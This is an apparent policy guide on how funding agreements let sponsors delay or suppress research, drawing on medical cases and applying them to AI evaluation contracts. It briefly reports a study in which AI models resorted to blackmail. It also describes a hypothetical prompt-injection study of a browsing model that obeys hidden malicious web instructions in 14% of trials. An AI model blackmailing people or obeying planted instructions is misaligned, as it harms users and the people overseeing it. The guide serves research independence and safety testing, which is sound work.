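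None of the agreements gave Coca-Cola complete control. The company could usually comment on a manuscript, and the researchers could ignore the comments unless they concerned confidential information. The South Carolina agreement allowed a delay of up to 120 days to protect patents or other proprietary interests. One of the Louisiana agreements required both parties' written approval for any paper published before the final report, although the same clause said Coca-Cola would not approve the content.

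Steele and colleagues were more worried about termination. The same Louisiana agreement required the university to stop work as soon as it received notice and hand over everything, including unfinished work.

But the emails contained no evidence that Coca-Cola had used this power to suppress a finding. The company dropped one programme in South Carolina after months of silence, with no sign that the findings were the reason. Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it has no right to prevent publication and does not make funding depend on results.

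The absence of a known case among five contracts is weak evidence that companies don't use such clauses to suppress results. If a company did so under one contract in ten, the chance of finding no case in a random sample of five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. These five also weren't a random sample, because they came from public bodies that answered the requests, and some of those bodies redacted material.

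The study provides stronger evidence about disclosure. A paper from the South Carolina project described its funding as an "unrestricted research grant". But the university's director of sponsored awards had written in an email that the studies were not unrestricted, and that Coca-Cola had a substantial say in how researchers conducted them and handled the results.

### How often researchers report pressure

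Contracts can't show how often funders interfere, so some studies ask researchers. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues asked researchers from 208 published trials of ways to change health behaviour, such as programmes to help people stop smoking, about seven kinds of pressure from the funder. Researchers from 104 trials replied, and 18 of the 98 who answered these questions (18%) reported at least one kind. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to publish because the results were unfavourable, and six said it had asked them to change their conclusions.

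No researchers funded only by industry reported any pressure. The highest rate, 28%, was among those funded by government agencies whose main job was not research. This shows that a funder can have a strong interest in the result without selling anything, though the groups were too small to show that companies behave better than governments. A health department, for example, may not want to read that a programme it has already announced failed.

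The overall figure is very uncertain because half the authors didn't reply. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true rate among the 208 trials could be as low as 9%, if none of those who didn't reply had experienced pressure, or as high as 59%, if all of them had. The survey also didn't ask what the contracts said, so it can't show whether the funders relied on a clause or simply made their wishes known.

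In an older American survey, which Rennie's editorial also describes, David Blumenthal and colleagues found that almost 20% of 2,167 university life scientists had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of the 410 who reported a delay, 28% (about 5% of the whole sample) said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. But Rennie points out that it isn't clear whether the sponsors or the scientists themselves wanted the delay.

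### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three competing products. Dong's earlier work had favoured Synthroid, and she and the company expected the new study to do the same. The company provided $250,000, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say" (1997).

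The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 made the data confidential and barred her from publishing them "without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She assumed the clause was routine. The university prohibited such clauses but did not catch this one because it had no general central review of these contracts until 1993.

Boots Pharmaceuticals then took over Flint. Boots staff inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems. Dong had the results by the end of 1990. The team had given 22 women each of the four products in random order, for at least six weeks each. It found the products bioequivalent, meaning roughly that the body absorbs the same amount of the drug at the same rate. The team estimated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching to the cheaper products.

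Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. The company listed scores of supposed flaws and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and one internal memo called the company's conduct "harassment". In April 1994 Dong and her colleagues submitted the paper to JAMA, with a letter explaining that Boots had funded the work and objected to it. Five experts reviewed the paper, and JAMA scheduled it for publication on January 25, 1995.

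A university lawyer had reassured Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. On January 13, JAMA received her letter withdrawing the paper.

Boots was selling its drug business at the time. The German company BASF bought it that March for $1.4 billion and made it part of BASF's Knoll subsidiary. In July a company researcher, Gilbert Mayor, published a reanalysis of Dong's data in a journal where he was an associate editor. The reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team.

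The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the Food and Drug Administration told Knoll that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed that month to stop blocking the paper, and JAMA published it on April 16, 1997, with its content unchanged.

Rennie worked for both JAMA and Dong's university, so he was not a neutral narrator. But Knoll apologised for blocking the paper, so the central fact isn't in dispute. The company still argued that the study was flawed, and it denied a claim by the paper's senior author, Francis Greenspan, that he had twice been threatened with a possible lawsuit. Rennie conceded that levels of an important hormone differed in individual patients even though the averages were similar, which might matter to someone switching products.

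The clause accounts for only the last 27 months of the more than six years between the results and the paper. Most of the earlier delay came from arguments about method, which a sponsor with only a right to comment could also have prolonged. But when Dong decided to stop arguing and publish, the clause let the company block publication.

Boots never had to go to court to stop publication, because the university feared a large claim for damages. Rennie thought the university should have asked a judge to rule on the clause, and doubted that Boots would have sued over a published paper. Nobody can test that guess, but Boots was selling a $1.4 billion business and would have had reasons to avoid the publicity.

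### Why suppressed work is hard to count

The most direct test of whether clauses change what researchers publish would be to compare similar studies with and without them. Kasenda and colleagues' figures allow a crude version of this comparison. Of the 393 trials in which the company could review or reject papers, 240 (61%) led to a journal article, compared with 28 (72%) of the 39 trials with no restrictions.

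The 39 trials are too few to rule out chance as the cause of this apparent suppression, and academics were running most of them. The publication rate was even lower, at 56%, for trials whose protocols mentioned no publication agreement or referred to one the researchers couldn't see. The comparison also can't show whether a sponsor changed the text of a published paper.

Surveys have a different problem, because researchers usually find respondents through published papers. Suppose funders support 200 projects, block 20 papers and demand changes to ten others. They have interfered with 30 projects, or 15%. A survey that recruited from the 180 published papers would find only the ten demands for changes, or about 6%. McCrabb and colleagues sampled this way and say they probably underestimated suppression. The older Danish sample likewise included only trials that led to a publication.

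The people who know most about a blocked paper may be unable to discuss it. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask Knoll to release Dong's study, Greenspan stayed away, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study.

In the 1990s, Nancy Olivieri broke a confidentiality agreement with a drug's manufacturer to report that the drug was losing its effect and might be harming patients. The company tried and failed to stop her presentation, but on her lawyer's advice, she would not speak to Rennie about the case. Paludan-Müller and colleagues also had to sign confidentiality agreements to read the trial documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the restrictions they found.

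Researchers also abandon projects for ordinary reasons, such as a failed experiment or a student who leaves. An unpublished study is not evidence of suppression unless someone can find out why it is unpublished. Studies that researchers decided not to propose leave no record.

### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) began working with outside academics to study how its platforms affected the American presidential election. The academics planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm.

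Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for three years, sitting in on more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for others. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

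Wagner's objections mostly concern what happened before anyone wrote a paper. Meta could refuse an analysis on privacy or legal grounds. The academics never held the raw data, and Meta didn't let them invent new features to test. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used another kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

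Meta's researchers also influenced the order of the papers by recommending that the experiments be finished first. They told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to show large effects. The resulting headlines suited Meta, but the experiments were also quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order.

The academics did resist pressure over publicity. Meta wanted its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to release a statement about the findings before the papers came out. The lead academics objected strongly, and Meta waited. When the statement appeared, Wagner and *Science* thought it went further than the results justified.

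Columbia Journalism Review reports that several of the project's researchers, and Wagner himself, said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. In 2025 Krause and colleagues wrote in the journal *PNAS* that research of this kind gave companies control over how researchers coded their variables. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer rejected this description of their studies but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data.

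The critics' answer, *Reply to González-Bailón et al.*, argues that findings are hard to replicate when they rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. It also discusses Meta's "break glass" measures, emergency changes to its platforms around the election. In the experiment on the order of posts, the algorithm's feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. But the emergency changes overlapped with the experiment, and during that period users saw more news from trustworthy sources relative to untrustworthy ones. The experiment may therefore have tested a version of the algorithm that showed a smaller share of untrustworthy news than usual.

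Meta was trying to limit misinformation during a tense election, which gave it an obvious reason for the changes unrelated to the study. But the changes could affect the result as much as an edit to the paper would, and the academics' control over the text didn't protect them against this. An AI developer could similarly change a model while outsiders were testing it.

### What this implies for AI developers

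None of the contract studies above examined AI developers' agreements, so their percentages are not estimates for AI. Some individual cases are documented, however. Anthropic has disclosed how much it withheld from three groups studying its usage data, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its autumn assessment. Anthropic used a contractual power in these cases, but they don't show that it was trying to hide bad news.

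Researchers have also published findings that developers would not have welcomed. Epoch reported a much lower FrontierMath score for an OpenAI model than OpenAI had, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's own fellows published the study in which models resorted to blackmail. These examples show that developers don't suppress every unfavourable finding, but not how often they do suppress one, because a blocked paper would not be public.

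In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, an employee who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and left the company, and says Google fired her. The paper was published the following year with Emily Bender of the University of Washington as first author. Bender did not need Google's permission to publish, but a grantee would need the funder's permission if the contract contained an approval clause.

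Some of the evidence from medicine probably applies to AI. Dong signed a clause she thought was routine, without central review, and a researcher who accepts a developer's online terms alone is in much the same position. Dependence on a few companies may also matter. Knoll provided more than 60% of the American Thyroid Association's commercial sponsorship, and the association narrowly voted against asking Knoll to release Dong's paper. Researchers who need access to the most capable AI models can likewise get it from only a few companies.

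Other features of AI research make suppression less effective. Repeating Dong's study would have taken new patients and many months, whereas another laboratory can often test a publicly available model within days. If a developer blocked a paper about such a model, someone else could easily publish the same finding. This protection disappears when the finding depends on an unreleased model or internal records, and it is weaker for models that developers soon replace.

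Medicine also keeps much better track of unpublished work. Kasenda and colleagues could identify 259 trials without a full journal article because ethics committees had kept the protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), guidance on the content of trial protocols, now recommends that they state any authority the funder has over the analysis and reporting. Most AI experiments need no ethics approval and leave no public record until someone posts a paper. If a developer blocked the paper, an outsider would have no protocol to compare with the published literature and might never learn that the experiment happened.

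## Reviewing and negotiating a whole agreement

The best time to protect a finding is before the institution signs. A full review has seven steps:

1. Collect every document that governs the project, including the online terms, and save a dated copy of each.
2. Mark every clause that could affect what the team tests, keeps, publishes or says in public. Include the definitions.
3. Ask of each clause who decides, on what grounds, for how long, and whether the team may disclose it.
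4. Read the marked clauses in pairs, looking for combinations that are worse than either clause alone.
5. Decide which terms would make the institution turn down the money.
6. Send the funder replacement wording, with a reason for each change.
7. Draft the disclosure statement for the eventual paper, and check that the agreement allows every sentence of it.

### An invented agreement

Suppose a developer called Maple offers a university $200,000 and $50,000 in API credits for a one-year study of its model. The team wants to know whether the model, when it browses the web for a user, obeys malicious instructions hidden in the pages it reads. Three documents govern the project: Maple's terms of service, its usage policy and a research agreement with these clauses:

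> 1. The Institution shall send the Funder each manuscript 60 days before submission and shall consider the Funder's comments.
> 2. "Confidential Information" means all non-public information about the Funder, its models or this Agreement. The Institution shall not disclose Confidential Information, and shall destroy it when this Agreement ends.
> 3. The Institution owns the Results and grants the Funder a permanent, non-exclusive licence to use them for any purpose.
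> 4. The Institution shall follow the Funder's terms of service and usage policy, as the Funder updates them.
> 5. Either party may end this Agreement on 30 days' notice. Unused credits then expire.

Someone who read only clause 1 would think the team could publish anything after two months. The table ranks the clauses by the risk they pose to an unfavourable finding.

| Rank | Clause | Who decides, and on what grounds | For how long | Worst outcome |
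|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secrecy (2) | Maple, on any grounds | No end date | The team can never publish the finding |
| 2 | Usage policy (4) | Maple, which can also change the policy | The whole project | The team can't run the experiment, or loses its account for running it |
| 3 | Termination (5) | Maple, without giving a reason | Permanent after 30 days | The team has only a preliminary result |
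| 4 | Review (1) | The university, after considering Maple's comments | 60 days per manuscript | The warning comes late |
| 5 | Licence (3) | Maple | Permanent | Maple publishes its own account first |

The team may not disclose any of these clauses, because the agreement itself is confidential.

The usage policy ranks second, narrowly ahead of Maple's right to terminate. Hiding malicious instructions in web pages is an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, so the team would break the policy on the first day, while Maple might never use its right to terminate. If the project were a harmless survey of the model's political opinions, termination would be the greater risk.

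### Clauses that combine badly

The review and secrecy clauses together give Maple an approval right. Suppose the model obeys the hidden instructions in 14% of trials. The team can submit its paper after 60 days, but the secrecy clause covers the 14% result, so the team needs Maple's permission to publish that figure. The university could argue that the review clause would be pointless if the parties had not expected the team to publish, and a court might well agree. But the University of California was unwilling to take that kind of risk for Betty Dong, and the university in this agreement might also be unwilling.

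The review period is also twice as long as the notice period. If the team sends Maple the paper on October 1 and Maple gives notice the same day, the team loses access on October 31, but the review runs until November 30. The team could not run any experiment that Maple asked for in November or that a journal's reviewers asked for later. The secrecy clause would also require the team to destroy its records of the model's behaviour, which are the evidence for its paper.

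Maple may not even need to give notice, because the experiment breaks the usage policy. Maple could suspend the account immediately and truthfully cite the breach. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the finding had influenced the decision.

The licence is fairly harmless by itself. Combined with the secrecy clause, it would let Maple publish a reassuring summary of the results while the university had to stay silent. A company researcher did something similar with Dong's data.

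Early termination would also cost the university money. If the team spends at an even rate and Maple gives notice at the end of the seventh month, the university would be $66,667 short for the last four months, and about $16,667 in credits would expire.

### What to refuse, what to trade

The university should turn down Maple's money if the results stay confidential or if it can't name Maple as the funder. It also needs written permission for the hidden-instruction tests, because the study can't be done without them.

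It can be flexible about most other terms. The licence is a cheap concession, because the team plans to publish the results for everyone anyway. Sixty days is within the range that universities usually accept, so Maple can keep that number if it covers patents as well. Conceding both points makes it easier to insist on a narrow definition of confidential information. The university could propose:

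> (1) The Institution decides what to publish. It shall send the Funder each manuscript 60 days before submission. Within that time the Funder may comment, file patent applications and require the removal of its Confidential Information. If the Funder does not reply in time, the Institution may publish. The Funder may review only new material in a revised version, for no more than five working days. (2) "Confidential Information" means non-public information that the Funder gives the Institution and marks "confidential" or, after a conversation, confirms as confidential in writing within 15 days. It does not include Results, model outputs or observations of how models behave. The duty of secrecy lasts three years, or longer for trade secrets that remain secret. The Institution may keep one secure copy of its records to defend the Results. (3) The Institution owns the Results and grants the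 Funder a permanent, non-exclusive licence to use them. The Funder shall not publish the Results until the Institution has done so or a year has passed since the Project ended, except to warn users of a hazard. (4) The Researchers may run the tests in Schedule 1, including attempts to bypass safeguards. Later changes to the Funder's policies do not affect this permission. The Funder may pause access only to prevent serious harm, and a person outside its product team shall review the pause within five working days. (5) Either party may end this Agreement on 90 days' notice. The Funder shall pay for all work done and all commitments that the Institution cannot cancel. The Researchers keep their remaining credits for six months. The right to publish survives termination. (6) The Institution may disclose this Agreement and how the Funder has used its rights under it. (7) This Agreement prevails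 over the Funder's terms of service, its usage policy and any non-disclosure agreement.

The team should also check the new clauses in pairs. Access now lasts longer than the review, because the notice period is 90 days. Maple can't use its right to remove confidential information to delete the 14% figure, because the definition of confidential information excludes that figure.

Maple's lawyers will probably object to clause 7, since it could override ordinary rules such as a ban on sharing passwords. The university could limit the clause to conflicts with the first six clauses. If Maple doesn't want its prices known, clause 6 could let the company black out commercial figures other than the total support.

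The agreement should also protect the study's method. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and safeguards* describes an assessment programme that fixes its test scenarios and scoring criteria before anyone reviews the system's outputs. The applicant may correct facts but does not control the conclusions, and the fee does not depend on a favourable finding. If Maple had accepted the scoring rules in advance, it would find it harder to spend years attacking them, as Boots did with Dong's study.

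### Model contracts

A contracts office will find it easier to defend a change that already appears in a published model agreement. *Model agreements for collaborative research*, a British guide, recommends the Lambert toolkit as a starting point for negotiations. The toolkit has seven model agreements between one institution and one company, plus a guide to choosing among them. *Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018) is the closest to Maple's project. Under it, the university owns the results and the company gets a non-exclusive licence. Some of its terms are optional, and others give the parties a choice of numbers.

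| Point | Maple's draft | Lambert Agreement 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before submission | 60 days | 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Company's powers | Comment, plus secrecy over all results | Delay for patents up to an agreed limit; block its own confidential background |
| If the company doesn't reply | Not covered | Publication may proceed, with an optional exception for confidential background |
| Length of secrecy | No end date | Optional limit of 3, 5, 7 or 10 years after the project |
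| Company's right to end the project early | 30 days' notice | Optional; suggested minimum of three months |
| Costs if it does | Not covered | Company pays for work done and commitments the university can't cancel |
| Publishing after termination | Not covered | Right survives |

The Lambert agreement also requires the company to indemnify the university against claims arising from the company's use of the results. A matching indemnity from the university is optional. Google's application terms instead require the applicant to indemnify Google.

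The Lambert agreement is not enough on its own for a study of an AI model. Its right to publish applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Agreement", wording that doesn't clearly override a separate usage policy. The agreement also has no terms on suspended accounts or attempts to bypass safeguards. A team using it would need to add clauses 4 and 7 of the revised Maple agreement.

Choosing the wrong Lambert agreement could let a developer block publication. According to the toolkit's summary in *University and business collaboration agreements*, university staff and students have publication rights under Agreement 4A, which divides the results between the parties. However, one optional definition in *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) gives the company every result directly related to the "characteristics" or "use" of the materials it supplied. If those materials include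 an AI model, the definition covers almost any finding about how the model behaves. The company's results count as its confidential information, and it can block their publication if it can't patent them or has chosen not to. Nobody can patent the finding that a model obeys hidden instructions 14% of the time, so the developer could apparently block a paper reporting it.

This division of results makes more sense for a company that supplies a chemical and wants to own improvements to it. A university studying a developer's model should reject that definition or use Agreement 1.

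Other templates are useful for particular clauses. eCampusOntario's *OCIP Research and Collaboration Agreement* (2023) requires every publication to acknowledge the company's support, which prevents a dispute over naming the funder. It also lets a student have a thesis examined without waiting for the company's review. The revised Maple agreement takes its 15-day limit for confirming spoken secrets from a Lund University template (2026). That template also keeps all results confidential until the parties publish them under the agreement. Maple's team should not copy that part, because the hidden instructions might also work on other companies' models, and the team would want to warn those companies before the paper appeared.

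### What AEF-1 adds

The Lambert toolkit supplies contract wording, whereas AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions that an evaluator should meet and disclose. Bak-Coleman quotes two conditions relevant to Maple's offer. The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest", including equity stakes.

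A university could probably meet the first condition, since $200,000 is a tiny part of its budget, but a three-person nonprofit that got most of its income from Maple might not. Neither could meet the second condition under Maple's original draft, because the secrecy clause covers the funding agreement itself.

Bak-Coleman objects that the rule on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI's models. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of Goodfire's work on OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

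In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for these evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and be open about their access and the terms of the evaluation. A university grant is a different arrangement, but a contracts office could cite the letter when a developer insists on keeping the terms secret.

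### Money that comes through a third party

A researcher can also take developers' money through a fund that someone else runs. How much independence this gives depends on who selects the projects, who sees drafts and whose models the researcher uses.

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 and has had more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, along with philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The four companies also founded the Forum, an industry body. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally administered the fund. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) says that a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience was to advise the fund.

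The Frontier Model Forum has run the AI Safety Fund directly since June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. In December 2025 its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum credited "a rigorous review process" but didn't name the reviewers, and neither the announcement nor the fund's main page covers who may see drafts.

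The fund had asked for these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. Some applicants may therefore have applied to an independent administrator but received their grant from an industry body. A grant agreement can guard against this by requiring the researcher's consent before another organisation takes over the funder's rights.

A grantee who plans to criticise a member company should ask whether that company can read proposals, progress reports or drafts, even though there is no sign that a member company used the fund to avoid criticism. Several of its grants support work that could embarrass developers, including SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

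In the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the project and sits between the developers and the researchers. Granted AI, a website about grants, reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of a £27 million funding round. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic organisations also joined. No single company is paying for most of the work, which should limit each company's influence. Public funding brings its own pressures, as the survey of health-behaviour trials found, so applicants should ask the Institute the same questions about proposals and drafts, and get the answers in the grant agreement.

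Neither fund can waive a developer's terms of service. If the team studied Maple's model with a grant from either fund, Maple's usage policy would still ban the experiment, and Maple could still suspend the team's account.

Maple might also see the tests long before anyone saw a draft, because every prompt passes through its servers. It could then train the model to resist those prompts before the team published. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation fully if the evaluators lack privacy from the developer. A fund that several developers support is well placed to negotiate one set of permissions and privacy terms for all its grantees.

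Some reformers want a more permanent arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Either would make an evaluator less dependent on one company's goodwill, but they would still need that company's permission for deep access.

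### When the terms are not negotiable

A small team often has to accept standard terms or go without the money. It can still ask what the terms mean. A useful email would be short:

> Please confirm that we may publish results about your public models without your approval, and that your usage policy allows the tests in the attached plan.

A clear "yes" from the developer may not amend the contract, especially if it requires signed amendments, but it would make a later objection much harder to sustain. If the developer doesn't reply, the team should assume it doesn't have permission.

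The team can also post its research plan publicly before it accepts the award, since a broad secrecy clause may prevent it from doing so after signing. The plan should state the question, the model and the expected date of the results. If no paper appears, outsiders will know that someone planned the study and can ask what happened.

Another option is to keep part of the project outside the agreement. The team could pay for a smaller study of a public model and use the developer's award only for work that needs special access. If the full study would use $50,000 in credits, a version with a tenth of the prompts would cost about $5,000. The terms of service would still apply to this smaller study, but the award's secrecy clause would not. The team could also develop its method on a model with downloadable weights, which it can keep using even if a developer closes its account.

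Joining with other applicants can also help. Google revised its supposedly nonnegotiable terms after several universities objected. A two-person laboratory benefits from such changes as much as a large one, so it should tell its contracts office about a bad clause even if it expects to lose the argument.

If the developer insists on owning or approving the results, the team should usually decline the award. It might accept for a short project if nobody's degree or job depends on it and the access would teach the team something it could use elsewhere. A doctoral student should not base a thesis on such an award.

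### A disclosure statement

Under the revised agreement, Maple's team could include this statement in its paper:

> Maple gave the university $200,000 in cash and $50,000 in API credits for this study of its model. The authors chose the methods and conclusions. Maple reviewed the manuscript for 60 days and could remove its confidential information, but could not block publication. It required one deletion, which does not affect the conclusions. Maple permitted all the tests the authors planned. It may use the results but does not own them. One author worked for Maple until 2025, and another owns shares in a competitor. The full agreement is in the supplementary material.

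Drafting this before signing is a good test of the agreement. Under Maple's original terms, the secrecy clause would rule out the first sentence.

The statement should cover personal ties that a sceptical reader might care about, even if no form requires it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But Gyges could make this argument only because METR had disclosed the ties.

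Indirect funding needs the same treatment. "The AI Safety Fund supported this work" is accurate, but few readers will know who pays for the fund. If the paper tests models from OpenAI and Google, a better sentence would be "The AI Safety Fund, whose funders include OpenAI and Google, supported this work."
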